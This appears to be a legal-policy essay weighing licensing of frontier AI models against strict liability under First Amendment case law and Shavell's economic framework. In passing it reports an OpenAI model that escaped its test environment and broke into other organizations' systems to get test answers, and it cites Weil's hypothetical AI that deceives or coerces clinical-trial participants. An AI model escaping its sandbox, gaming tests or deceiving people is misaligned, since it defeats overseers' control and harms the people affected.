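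An AI model is harder to divide in this way, because the file is the product. A law that blocks the release of weights also blocks whatever the file communicates, and a law that blocks hosted access blocks the text the model would produce. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that this doesn't matter for weights, because the government would be restricting them for the dangerous capabilities they enable, not for anything they express. If a court agreed, it would have no reason to apply *Freedman* to a rule about weights, but a drafter can't count on the same argument for hosted access.

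### Two proposals for licensing models

Mark and Scher predict that courts would probably uphold model approval as an "administrative" restraint if the scheme sets clear standards for approval and denial, requires a prompt decision, provides access to judicial review, and puts the burden on the government to justify a refusal. They think a content-neutral scheme can do without these procedures.

Mark and Scher's conditions are sound, but their prediction is too optimistic. *Freedman* was a licensing case, and the Court began with the same heavy presumption against validity that applies to the "classic" restraints they consider more severe than licensing. It held that a film licensing scheme needs the safeguards to be valid, but not that the safeguards make every licensing scheme valid. Mark and Scher also go slightly too far on content-neutral schemes, since *Thomas* excused the Park District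 from the *Freedman* procedures but still required clear standards.

Maryland's censors were looking for obscenity, which the First Amendment does not protect, so the Court could tell them what they had to prove. No court has recognized dangerous models as a category of unprotected speech. A frontier model's outputs include recipes, legal advice and poetry, most of which the government could never ban. Even a licensing scheme with perfect procedures would therefore need a separate justification for withholding all of these outputs to prevent a small amount of catastrophic misuse. Mark and Scher offer national security as that justification. *Holder* shows that it can succeed, but the law in that case prohibited particular dealings with named terrorist groups and did not require everyone who teaches international law to get approval first.

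One of their drafting suggestions is that licenses lapse unless the developer renews them, so that a company does not acquire an indefinite entitlement under the due process clause. That may help against a due process claim, but it would give officials regular opportunities to punish a developer for its model's past outputs. The Court in *Lakewood* identified this danger in the city's annual permits. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025) presents its analysis as a starting point for future work.

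Vagle would build First Amendment protections into the licensing of model weights whether or not weights are speech, and Mark and Scher similarly urge policymakers to assume a high level of protection. The main reason to include these protections is uncertainty about how courts will classify weights. If weights turn out not to be speech, the government will have followed some procedures it didn't strictly need. If they are speech and the law lacks safeguards, a court may strike down the whole regime, possibly after the agency has spent years building it. The safeguards would also make it harder for an administration to favor friendly companies, which is a benefit even if weights are not speech.

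A short deadline and a burden of proof on the government will sometimes let through a dangerous model because the agency lacked the time or evidence to stop it, and that mistake can't be undone once the weights are published. Whether these safeguards are worth the risk depends on how likely courts are to treat weights as speech and how often the agency would need more time. The case for safeguards is stronger for a law that also covers hosted access, like the sample approval statute, because users' rights are more clearly involved.

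### Marking the sample approval statute

The 45-day period is the easiest part of the statute to defend. It falls between Littleton's usual 40 days and the 50 to 57 days the Court rejected in *Teitel*, and testing a frontier model is harder than watching a film. A court would probably accept 45 days for a content-neutral rule and might accept it for a content-based one, particularly if developers could submit models early.

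But if the agency ignores the deadline, the developer still can't release the model. Dallas's ordinance had much the same defect, since inspectors could hold back a license indefinitely by never turning up. This clause probably fails under either version of the rules. The simplest fix is to let the developer release the model unless the agency has gone to court by day 45.

The phrase "unacceptable risk" is also likely to fail, although the government has one good argument from *Thomas*. The Chicago rules in that case let officials refuse an event that would present an "unreasonable danger" to health or safety, and the Court found the grounds for refusal specific enough. But a judge knows roughly what makes a crowd in a park dangerous and can compare one event with hundreds of others. No comparable body of experience exists for frontier models, and the statute does not limit the kinds of evidence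 that count. The statute needs a list of dangerous capabilities and a threshold for each, published before the developer applies.

The statute has no provision on disclosing test results, so the agency could refuse a model based on a classified test without telling the developer what went wrong. The developer would then have to challenge a record it had not seen. Publishing the results in full would also be a mistake, because a report on how a model helped design a pathogen could help someone design one. Judges already handle classified evidence in criminal trials, and a similar procedure could let the court and the developer's security-cleared lawyers see the results while the public gets a summary.

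The last clause, which makes the developer sue, fails the full *Freedman* test. It might survive the relaxed version because frontier developers can afford to sue, but the usual slow pace of administrative litigation would still be a problem. A cautious drafter would put the burden of going to court on the government and set a deadline for the court to rule.

| Clause | As written | Redraft |
|---|---|---|
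| Time limit | 45 days from application | 45 days, with the option to submit a nearly finished model early; a judge may extend the period once, by up to 30 days, for a stated reason |
| Standard | "Unacceptable risk" of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | The model must exceed a published capability threshold and substantially increase an attacker's chance of killing more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in physical damage, compared with tools already public; the agency may not consider the model's opinions |
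| Silence | No release without written approval | The developer may release the model unless the agency has sued by the deadline |
| Test results | No provision | Written reasons and full results for the judge and the developer's cleared lawyers; a public summary without dangerous details |
| Going to court | The developer sues, and the court reviews the agency's record | The agency sues and must prove its case; the judge decides afresh within 60 days, after which any ban ends unless the judge has ordered otherwise |

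Under the redraft, if the developer in the earlier example applies on March 1, the agency must sue by April 15 or allow the release. If it sues, the judge must rule by June 14. The developer therefore waits at most 105 days for a judge's decision, or 135 if the agency gets its extension. Under the original statute, the developer could still be waiting for the agency's first answer in the fall.

### What redrafting cannot cure

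The redraft makes the standard clearer but not necessarily content-neutral, because tests of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons will often still depend on the information in its answers. If a court treats the standard as content-based, the government must satisfy strict scrutiny even if the licensing procedure is good.

Clear thresholds also leave gaps. If testers find a danger that the rules don't list, the agency can't block the model because of it until it has changed the rules. According to Mark and Scher, a significant federal rule can spend up to 90 days in White House review, 30 to 60 days in public comment and another 90 days in a second review. That is up to eight months, not counting the time to write the rule. Congress could exempt the agency from some of these steps. It could also add a catch-all ground for unforeseen dangers, but a broad one would restore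 much of the discretion that the redraft removed.

Procedural safeguards also cannot establish the near-certainty of harm that *Nebraska Press* requires, and tests on an unreleased model rarely can. Putting the burden of proof on the government makes a ban even harder for the agency to defend. Some judges may respond by deferring to national security officials, which would uphold the ban but leave the developer with less protection than the scheme provides on paper.

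Finally, every covered developer still has to wait, including those whose models are harmless. A 45-day wait is much easier to defend than an indefinite one, but if strict scrutiny applies, the government must still show why a liability rule, which would let every developer release immediately, would not be enough.

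## Whether courts treat liability after harm as the milder measure

A developer who argues that Congress should have relied on liability can cite a line of U.S. Supreme Court decisions from 1939 to 2014. In each, the Court struck down a rule that restricted speech to prevent some harm, and in most it pointed out that the government could punish the wrongdoers instead. But the harms in those cases were fairly small, and the wrongdoers were usually not the speakers. Other decisions treat damages themselves as a serious restriction on speech.

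### Litter, fraud and blocked doorways

The line of cases begins with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Schneider v. State* (1939), which combined four cases. Three concerned bans on handing out leaflets in the street, in Los Angeles, Milwaukee and Worcester, Massachusetts. The cities wanted to prevent litter. In Worcester, the defendants had handed out leaflets about a protest meeting on unemployment insurance, and people who took them had dropped about thirty on the ground. The Court held that keeping the streets clean was not a good enough reason to stop someone from giving a leaflet to a willing reader. It said the cities could instead punish the people who threw the leaflets on the street.

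In the fourth case, Irvington, New Jersey, required door-to-door canvassers to get a permit from the police. Officers fingerprinted and photographed each applicant and had to refuse anyone they judged not to be of good character. A Jehovah's Witness had canvassed without a permit. The Court said the town could instead make fraud and trespass crimes. Even if that was "less efficient and convenient" than screening people in advance, efficiency did not justify restricting speech.

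In *Village of Schaumburg v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1980), a Chicago suburb refused permits to charities that spent less than 75 percent of their receipts on charitable purposes. The village argued that such groups were really businesses, so calling themselves charities was fraud. The environmental group that sued had spent about 45 percent of its income on fundraising and administration in 1975. The U.S. Supreme Court repeated the passage from *Schneider* and told the village to prosecute fraudulent claims directly.

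In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a more flexible rule from North Carolina. The state presumed that a professional fundraiser's fee was unreasonable if it exceeded 35 percent of the money collected, but let the fundraiser argue otherwise. It also required fundraisers to get a license and tell donors what share of past collections had reached charities. The Court thought the state could instead enforce its antifraud law and publish the fundraisers' financial reports itself.

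The latest case in the line is *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014). Massachusetts had barred most people from standing within 35 feet of an abortion clinic's entrance, which kept the challengers from talking quietly with patients. The U.S. Supreme Court listed several alternatives, such as prosecuting people who blocked the door and seeking injunctions against particular offenders. The state said it had tried these, but the Court found that the state could not identify a single such prosecution in at least 17 years and that the last injunctions it cited dated from the 1990s. A police captain had testified that fixed zones would make his officers' job much easier, but the Court rejected ease of enforcement as a justification.

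*McCullen* matters for AI because the Court required the state to show that measures burdening substantially less speech would fail, even though it considered the zones content-neutral and applied only intermediate scrutiny. This is compatible with *Paxton*, which holds that a law can pass intermediate scrutiny without being the least restrictive option. The government may reject an alternative that burdens slightly less speech, but it has to explain why one that burdens substantially less would not work. So even if a court treats the sample approval statute as content-neutral, the government could still have to show that liability would fail, provided that liability burdens substantially less speech than approval does.

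In one of these cases, *Watchtower Bible & Tract Society of New York v. Village of Stratton* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court pointed to a different kind of alternative. The village of Stratton, Ohio, required a permit for anyone going door to door to promote a cause. The permit was free, and the mayor's office apparently issued one to anybody who filled in the form, but eight justices voted against the rule. The Court observed that residents could put up "No Solicitation" signs or refuse to talk, and did not recommend prosecuting anyone.

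The Court struck down Stratton's permit requirement even though it was far less demanding than the sample approval statute, which suggests that AI approval could fail too. But the Court was worried about people who don't resemble frontier developers: those who want to remain anonymous, those whose religion forbids asking permission to preach, and those who decide on a Saturday to campaign against the mayor.

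### How far the preference carries

Damages and prosecution are a tolerable response to littering, fraud and blocked doorways because responding late does relatively little harm. Someone can sweep up thirty leaflets, a court can order a dishonest fundraiser to repay donors, at least if the money is still there, and the police can clear a doorway by telling people to move. *Schneider* itself contrasts freedom of speech with "public convenience". A government defending AI approval would instead argue that no remedy helps people who are already dead.

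Chief Justice Rehnquist raised irreversible harm in his *Watchtower* dissent. Two teenagers had murdered two Dartmouth College professors after getting into their home by pretending to conduct an environmental survey. Rehnquist argued that the Constitution did not require the village of Stratton to suffer its own crime wave before acting. The majority replied that the ordinance did not appear to cover people taking surveys, so it would not have stopped the killers, and that the village had no evidence of crime by canvassers. Because both replies concern the evidence for this particular ordinance, they leave open whether a permit rule would be valid if it did prevent murders.

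The Court has also accepted that enforcement after the fact is sometimes inadequate. In *Burson v. Freeman* (1992), it upheld a ban on campaigning within 100 feet of a polling place. The Court later explained in *McCullen* that many violations would have gone unnoticed, because voter intimidation is hard to detect and state law generally kept police away from the polls. Violations were easier to detect at a clinic with officers and cameras outside. For AI, this distinction favors stricter rules for published weights, because an attacker who runs a model on a private computer leaves the developer no record, whereas a company offering hosted access can keep logs.

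The requirement in *McCullen* that the government first seriously try other methods is hard to apply to a catastrophe, because testing whether liability prevents a mass-casualty attack means risking one. A court could more reasonably require the government to consider methods that have worked elsewhere, which Massachusetts had also failed to do. Congress could do this by studying liability in other dangerous industries and recording why it found liability insufficient for AI.

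A more awkward point for developers is that the courts in these cases mostly recommended punishing somebody other than the speaker. The closest equivalent for AI would be prosecuting the person who attacked the hospital's computers. Charging the developer for the attack is closer to what Milwaukee did in *Schneider*, where the city in effect made speakers liable after the harm for what their readers did. Police arrested a leafleteer only if the people who took the leaflets littered, and Wisconsin's highest court upheld the ordinance partly for that reason. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this practice did not make the ordinance constitutional.

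Reading *Schneider* to forbid AI liability would be a stretch, since Milwaukee's ordinance banned all leafleting on its face and the harm was trivial. But the case supports criminal laws against attackers better than the sample liability statute. Developers have a stronger argument in the presumption against prior restraint, because the Court in *Near* specifically recommended libel suits against the publisher.

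### When damages restrict speech

*New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) is the main reason to doubt that damages are always the lighter burden. An Alabama jury had awarded a public official $500,000 over a newspaper advertisement that contained factual errors. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that the First Amendment didn't apply to a lawsuit between private parties, because Alabama's courts were applying state law to punish speech.

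The award was a thousand times the maximum fine under Alabama's criminal libel statute, and the Court said that fear of such damages might inhibit speakers more than fear of prosecution. Tone (2026), in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, thinks the effect is arguably stronger for AI developers. Unlike a newspaper, which can check each sentence before printing it, a developer can't check what its model will write, so it may block whole subjects. Tone works for FIRE, a free speech advocacy group that opposes broad liability.

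The Court responded to this danger by narrowing liability, so that public officials can win only by proving that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. It did not suggest that newspapers seek approval before publishing. *Sullivan* therefore shows that damages can silence people, but it offers little support to a government that wants to replace damages with licensing.

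*Smith v. California*, the bookseller case that Barthold applies to AI companies, concerns strict liability, because the Los Angeles ordinance punished sellers even if they had no idea what was in a book. The sample liability statute imposes damages, not a criminal conviction, and applies only after an event with losses above $500 million, whereas Smith could go to jail without having hurt anyone. Still, the statute shares the feature of the ordinance that troubled the Court, because a developer can't escape liability by showing that it neither knew nor had reason to know what its model would say.

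Lower courts have mostly refused to let people recover for injuries that result from following published information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating wild mushrooms they had picked relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. They sued the publisher for strict product liability and negligence, and the Ninth Circuit rejected both claims. It reasoned that a book's ideas, unlike its paper and binding, are not a product. It also held that publishers have no duty to verify what their authors write.

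Tone lists similar decisions about the game *Dungeons & Dragons*, an Ozzy Osbourne song and a manual on metalsmithing. In a more recent case, a family blamed Netflix's recommendation algorithm for showing a series about suicide to a girl who later killed herself. The family argued that its claim was about the algorithm rather than the series, but the court rejected the claim because it still depended on the series' content. Developers can expect plaintiffs to argue in the same way that their claims are about a chatbot's design rather than its output.

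*Winter* only partly helps developers, however. The court distinguished the mushroom book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, and suggested that software that fails to do what its designers intended might also be a product. A model that controls a water pump looks more like the charts, while one that explains which mushrooms are edible looks more like the book.

The best-known decision in the other direction is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997). A contract killer used many of the instructions in *Hit Man*, a manual for murderers, to kill three people in Maryland. The Fourth Circuit let the victims' families sue the publisher, Paladin, for aiding and abetting. But Paladin had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended to help criminals and knew that some would use the book. A developer that tries to stop its model from helping murderers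 has made no such concession. Tone acknowledges that repeated warnings about misuse could make harm easier to foresee, but they would not prove that the developer wanted it.

To receive strict scrutiny, a developer that proposes liability as an alternative to approval has to argue that its model's answers are protected speech and that the approval rule depends on their content. If it succeeds, *Winter* and *Smith* may prevent Congress from imposing strict liability for many of the same answers. The government could then argue that the alternative is unconstitutional, or that the liability Congress could still impose would reach only developers who intend harm and deter hardly anyone else.

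The developer's best response is to limit its proposal to what a model does. During an internal test, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into other organizations' systems to find the test's answers. Tone accepts the distinction between conduct and speech, and sees no great First Amendment difficulty in ordinary tort suits over conduct like that. The distinction would preserve liability for an agent that attacks a water plant by itself, but it would be much less useful if the model had only explained to a terrorist how to grow a pathogen. Approval rules that test for biological danger have the same weakness.

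### Volokh's argument and the replies

In *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, law professor Eugene Volokh considers libel suits over false statements that AI models make about real people. He predicts that a few well-founded victories would lead to many weaker suits, each expensive to defend. Juries might find even the best available design unreasonable because it still let some false statements through. Companies would respond by limiting what their models say about real people, including true statements.

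Volokh's constitutional argument starts from *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974), which allows negligence suits over some false statements because falsehood has no constitutional value. The Court had in mind a reporter writing one story, who can take extra care if it is about a private person and knows that the negligence rule does not apply if it is about a senator. An AI company can't check each answer, and its model can't reliably tell private people from public figures. The company's precautions could therefore also weaken the model's answers about politicians, which are the kind of speech the Court has tried hardest to protect.

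Volokh also sets out the replies. Makers of other products face design suits even though such suits can discourage innovation, on the theory that new products should not come at the expense of the people they injure. The threat of damages can also lead companies to invent safer designs. Nobody gives driverless cars immunity to encourage innovation. Justice White made a similar point about the press, noting that other businesses pay for the damage they do as a cost of doing business. Volokh considers the question difficult.

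One compromise Volokh discusses is to allow negligent-design suits only for physical injury or property damage. The sample liability statute covers exactly those harms, so the argument against libel liability applies to it with less force. But Volokh also notes that courts generally reject negligence claims when valuable speech, including a true statement of fact, leads a listener to do harm. This is a problem for the statute but not for libel law, because libel is false by definition, while working instructions for a nerve agent are dangerous because they are accurate. A court might deny that such instructions have any value, but it could not base that conclusion on the exception in *Gertz* for false statements.

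Lyons reaches a similar result through *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), where the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment barred a damages claim for emotional distress against people who had picketed a soldier's funeral with anti-gay signs. The tort's definition mentions no particular message, but the jury could not have found the picketers liable without considering what their signs said. Lyons thinks courts can still hold developers liable for speech in unprotected categories, such as defamation, incitement and true threats.

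### The lawsuits of 2026

By August 2026, one tracker had counted nearly 100 US liability cases against AI developers, according to Tone. In one case, a Florida pastor blames ChatGPT's medical advice for a pulmonary embolism. In another, a father alleges that Google's Gemini led his son through violent "missions" that ended in the son's suicide.

The total has probably passed 100 since then. On October 14, the attorneys general of eight states filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI, and private plaintiffs filed five more complaints that week (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three suits against the company on October 16, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

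A developer might not regard liability as the gentler option, because the sums could be large. *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) compares the state suits with a social media addiction case that ended in a $16.7 billion settlement, and raises the possibility of bankruptcy for OpenAI. That is speculation at this stage.

Courts have not resolved the speech defense. The judge in *Garcia* left it undecided, and the parties then settled. The issue is before a federal court in Florida in a suit over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. In September, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow of one victim alleges that ChatGPT helped plan the attack, and has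 told the court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). This suit is a better guide than most to how courts would treat a catastrophic case, because the people killed were not the chatbot's users.

Developers have had less success with Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from most liability for what their users post. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that courts have rejected it as a defense for chatbots. Developers therefore depend more on the First Amendment and on ordinary tort defenses, such as that they owed no duty.

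There is little evidence on whether developers restrict what their models say because of these suits. Tone predicts that they will, but offers no measurements. Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended conversations in November 2025, while it faced several suits over harm to minors. OpenAI points to parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). But both companies were also under pressure from parents, the press and legislators, so it is hard to tell how much of this the lawsuits caused. A free society may also have reason to welcome some of these changes. To show that liability suppresses valuable speech, someone would have to test whether models refuse harmless questions more often after a major suit than before it.

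The state suits also show that litigation over past harm can lead to restraints on a developer before any further harm occurs. They ask for damages, civil penalties and orders changing how ChatGPT works. Xinhua reports that some of the demands would restrict the development of self-improving models unless the models can be shown to be aligned with human values. A developer under such an order would have to prove safety before going ahead, much as the publisher in *Near* would have had to satisfy a judge before starting another newspaper. The sample liability statute avoids this problem because it provides only for damages.

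### Comparing the burdens

Both sample statutes leave much existing law in place, including ordinary negligence suits, which a developer can face even after obtaining approval. The chill from suits like those of 2026 is therefore present under both statutes and should not count against one in particular. The relevant comparison is between the wait that the approval statute adds and the strict liability for disasters that the liability statute adds.

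| Added burden | Sample approval statute | Sample liability statute |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Until the agency answers, with no upper limit; in the redraft, 45 days, or up to 135 if the agency sues | None required by law |
| Expression lost | All outside use of the model during the wait, and permanently if the agency refuses | Whatever the developer removes or withholds to avoid paying for a disaster |
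| Who decides before release | One federal agency | Each developer, advised by its lawyers and insurers |
| Predictability | A yes or no, but on a vague standard | A clear rule, but no limit on the amount owed |
| Small developers | The cost of testing and of waiting without revenue | Insurance, and the risk of losing the whole company |
| Open-weight developers | The same wait as for hosted models | Liability for copies they can't update or recall |

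Suppose a hosted model has a useful life of 18 months, or about 540 days. A 45-day wait for approval would remove about 8 percent of that life for every user. If strict liability would instead lead the developer to make the model refuse an extra 2 percent of harmless requests, users would lose about four times as much use from the wait as from the refusals. Liability would be the heavier burden only if the extra refusals exceeded 8 percent. The gap is likely to be wider than this, because a developer seeking approval would probably also train its model to refuse some of the same requests to pass the agency's tests.

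Some lost uses matter more than others, but this arithmetic counts them all equally. During a wait for approval, people can still use last year's models. Refusals would mostly affect biologists and security researchers, and would continue for as long as the model was in use. A rule that delays everyone by six weeks may harm public knowledge less than one that permanently closes a few important subjects. However, a researcher whom one developer's model refuses can try a competitor's, while under the approval statute one agency decides for all developers.

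That difference matters to free speech law as well as to researchers. A company that withholds something for fear of damages is still exercising its own judgment. The fear comes from a government rule, as *Sullivan* recognized, but the government does not choose which answers to remove. An official who dislikes a model's politics could easily act on that dislike under the approval statute but would have almost no opportunity to do so under the liability statute. Jurors might share that dislike, but they would decide only after a disaster, and the plaintiffs would have to prove that the model caused it.

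The comparison is closer on predictability. In *Riley*, North Carolina proposed letting judges decide over time which fundraising fees were reasonable. The U.S. Supreme Court objected that speakers could not be made to wait years to learn what was allowed, and that the risk of litigation would itself discourage speech. Rehnquist, in dissent, called this speculation because nobody had shown that even one fundraiser would leave the state. The majority's objection applies to negligence, since a developer would have to guess what care is reasonable. Strict liability removes that guess, but the developer must still guess what criminals will do with the model.

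Liability can be the more restrictive measure when a company wants to publish a model's weights. Suppose publication would save users $1 billion and earn the company $30 million in related sales, but there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that someone will use the weights to cause $50 billion in property damage. A company rich enough to pay for that damage would keep the weights private, because the expected damages of $50 million exceed the $30 million it would earn. Users would lose a benefit twenty times the expected damage. An agency that weighed benefits against risks might approve the release within 45 days. The sample approval statute does not tell the agency to consider benefits, so an agency applying it might refuse.

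A company with only $20 million can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is $20,000 and it would probably publish. The disaster rule therefore restricts open release mainly for wealthy developers. Volokh's worry that liability favors rich companies over newcomers is more convincing for everyday suits, where even a successful defense is expensive. Neither sample statute reaches the smallest developers, because both apply only at 10^26 operations or more.

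Strict liability is therefore most likely to be more restrictive than a short review when the developer has a lot to lose, earns only a small share of the model's benefits, and can't correct the model after release. Hosted access rarely meets the last two conditions, because the company charges its users and can change or withdraw the model when it learns of a danger.

A court would probably find the liability statute less restrictive than the approval statute as written, because a wait with no upper limit could keep a harmless model from the public for years. The redraft would make the comparison much closer. For hosted access, liability would still be the less restrictive measure unless developers responded by making their models refuse a very wide range of requests. For published weights, the government could credibly argue that a 45-day wait restricts less than open-ended liability for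 every copy. It would need evidence that developers actually withhold weights for fear of damages, because the delay is written into the statute while the deterrent effect of liability has not been measured.

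## Whether liability would prevent catastrophic harm as well as approval

Even if liability burdens speech less than approval does, it counts as an alternative only if it would prevent about as much catastrophic harm. Nobody can test that directly, because no AI model has yet caused the kind of disaster that approval rules are meant to prevent. A court would have to rely on economic reasoning, evidence from smaller accidents, and its own view of how much to trust the government's predictions.

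### Shavell's four factors

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, set out the standard framework for this comparison in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He identified four factors that determine whether lawsuits or safety rules control a risk better: whether private parties or the government know more about it, whether whoever causes the harm could pay for all of it, whether the victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. Shavell thought societies' actual choices are broadly sensible, since they leave ordinary accidents mainly to liability and directly regulate serious hazards to health and the environment.

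On the whole, liability leaves decisions to people who know more about the model than an approval agency would. A developer has spent months watching its model succeed and fail, while an agency may first see it when the application arrives. For this reason, Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, expects agencies to make some rules too strict and others too lax. Courts need expertise too, and AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) warns that judges without it could steer the technology in unintended ways. Weil argues that a jury knows more than a regulator did beforehand, because by the time of a trial a specific system has failed in a specific way. But the government has knowledge that no developer or jury has, such as classified intelligence about foreign weapons programs.

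Liability can also discourage a developer from learning about its own model. If a company looks for a danger and finds one, it creates evidence that it knew about the danger. That evidence can expose it to punitive damages, an extra award meant to punish and deter. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, finds this especially disturbing for AI because the public depends heavily on developers to discover what might go wrong. Strict liability would at most partly solve the problem, since proof of recklessness would still raise the award.

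Liability's biggest weakness is that a company may be unable to pay for the harm it causes. Shavell (2008) explains in *Liability for Accidents* that a company that can't pay a judgment takes too little care and does too much of whatever is dangerous. Liability therefore works well only when a company's assets are close to the harm it might cause, whereas regulation doesn't depend on those assets. Any frontier developer could pay a $5 million judgment, but none could pay for the damage from an engineered pandemic. A developer's market value also overstates what it could pay, because that value depends on future sales and much of it would disappear if people learned that the company's model had helped kill thousands.

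Some victims would never sue. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that a person whose bank password is stolen may not find out that AI was involved, let alone whose model it was. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) raises the same problem for malware that a hacker writes with a model's help. Investigators would examine a catastrophe far more thoroughly than a stolen password, so this objection is weaker for catastrophic harm. But they might still be unable to identify the model if the attacker ran published weights on a private computer.

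Even plaintiffs who can identify the developer must persuade a court to hold it responsible for what a criminal did. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that some courts have shielded gun manufacturers from liability for misuse they could foresee, and that judges sometimes limit a company's liability simply because it would be enormous. The sample liability statute makes a developer pay if its model "causes" an event, which leaves judges free to limit liability on the same grounds. A careful drafter would specify that a criminal's involvement is no defense.

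Economists' standard remedy for harms that never lead to lawsuits is to raise the damages in the cases that succeed. If careless companies pay only half the time, Shavell would double the award. That works for pollution that is hard to trace, but it makes insolvency more likely when the original award is already too large to pay.

The costs of running the two systems are harder to compare. Lawsuits cost nothing until someone is hurt, whereas an agency has to examine safe and dangerous models alike. But Shavell cites estimates that legal and other costs average a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. At that rate, getting $800 million to the owners of wrecked water plants would cost at least another $800 million. An agency that reviews only models above 10^26 operations would have fairly few to examine, so the main burden of approval is likely to be delay.

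The framework supports liability for everyday harms, but a developer's inability to pay for a catastrophe is a strong reason to want something more. A companion paper, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), found that either liability or regulation could be better if only one is used, but that using both is generally best. That finding gives the government only limited support, because under *Ashcroft* it would have to show that liability alone leaves a serious gap, not merely that approval would add something to existing law.

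### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, using hypothetical figures, that a model has a 0.5 percent chance of causing $2 trillion in harm, an expected loss of $10 billion. The developer could eliminate the risk by spending $4 billion on better safeguards, which would leave society $6 billion better off. But if the developer can pay only $200 billion, its expected damages are 0.5 percent of that, or $1 billion, so it would not spend $4 billion to avoid them. It would need $800 billion in payable assets before the safeguards were worth buying, since 0.5 percent of $800 billion is $4 billion.

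Now suppose an agency reviews the model before release and prevents 60 percent of the $10 billion in expected harm, or $6 billion. If the delay costs users and the developer $1.5 billion, the review has a net benefit of $4.5 billion. It would cost more than it saves if it prevented less than 15 percent of the expected harm, or $1.5 billion. These figures leave out the cost of repairing or abandoning a model that fails the review.

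The comparison changes if a cheaper precaution exists. If the developer could halve the risk for $400 million, it would do so under the liability rule, because its expected damages would fall by $500 million.

| Case | Expected harm prevented | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability, developer can pay $200 billion | None | None | None |
| Liability, developer can pay over $800 billion | $10 billion | $4 billion | $6 billion |
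| Liability, $200 billion developer with a cheap precaution | $5 billion | $0.4 billion | $4.6 billion |
| Approval that catches 60 percent of the risk | $6 billion | $1.5 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Approval that catches 10 percent of the risk | $1 billion | $1.5 billion | Loss of $0.5 billion |

Liability with a cheap precaution slightly beats approval in the last column, which is the one an economist would mainly look at. A judge would look at the first column of figures, because under the legal test courts assess how well each measure serves the government's purpose and count delay as part of the burden on speech. In that column, liability with a cheap precaution achieves five-sixths of what approval does. Whether that is close enough depends on which version of the test a court follows, the one in *Playboy* or the stricter one in *Ashcroft*.

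The calculation also exposes a problem with the sample approval statute, which lets the agency refuse a model that might cause $1 billion in damage. A developer with $200 billion could easily pay for that, so the risk of its insolvency can't justify requiring approval. The government would need to raise the threshold closer to what developers can pay, or make a different argument, such as that money can't make up for lost lives.

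Being able to pay doesn't guarantee caution either. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) lists several other reasons why AI companies may take too little care, including a race for market share and overconfident founders. A company may also expect the government to rescue it. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which has an interest in the subject, but these problems are familiar in other industries. Because of them, a developer with $800 billion might still refuse the $4 billion safeguards.

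### Charging for near misses

Weil's main argument for liability is that developers profit from AI while other people bear much of the danger, so the law should make developers bear it too. Weil adds that regulators can require only the safety practices they know about, but a developer that expects to pay for every accident has a reason to invent better ones, and keeps that reason for as long as people use the model. Under an approval rule, Weil argues, a developer has little incentive to improve safety once it has permission.

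To deal with disasters too large for anyone to pay for, Weil proposes punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug, can't recruit enough people honestly, and secretly deceives or coerces them into taking part. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 in harm. The jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. The punitive damages would be that $2 billion split among the participants, so each would receive $20 million on top of the $100,000.

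The award in this example is large enough only if every equally risky deployment leads to a near miss and a successful lawsuit. If only one in ten does, the developer expects to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. Under Shavell's rule for missing lawsuits, the jury would have to multiply the award by ten and give each participant $200 million.

In the illustrative calculation, the developer needs another $3 billion in expected damages before it will buy the $4 billion safeguards. If it can pay at most $200 billion for a near miss, the chance of a near miss must be at least 1.5 percent, three times the chance of the catastrophe itself. That ratio seems plausible for AI agents that misbehave on their own, because they will probably cause small incidents before large ones. It is less plausible when a terrorist uses a model to build a biological weapon, because if the police foil the plot,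 nobody has been injured and so nobody can sue.

Weil's proposal also faces legal obstacles. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which Weil concedes would be hard to prove in most AI cases. A legislature could drop that requirement, but not the constitutional limits on punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court held that few punitive awards much above nine times the compensatory damages will satisfy due process. In Weil's example the ratio is 200 to 1. Under *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), juries also can't punish a company for injuries to people who are not part of the case, but a near-miss award is meant to charge the company for endangering everyone else.

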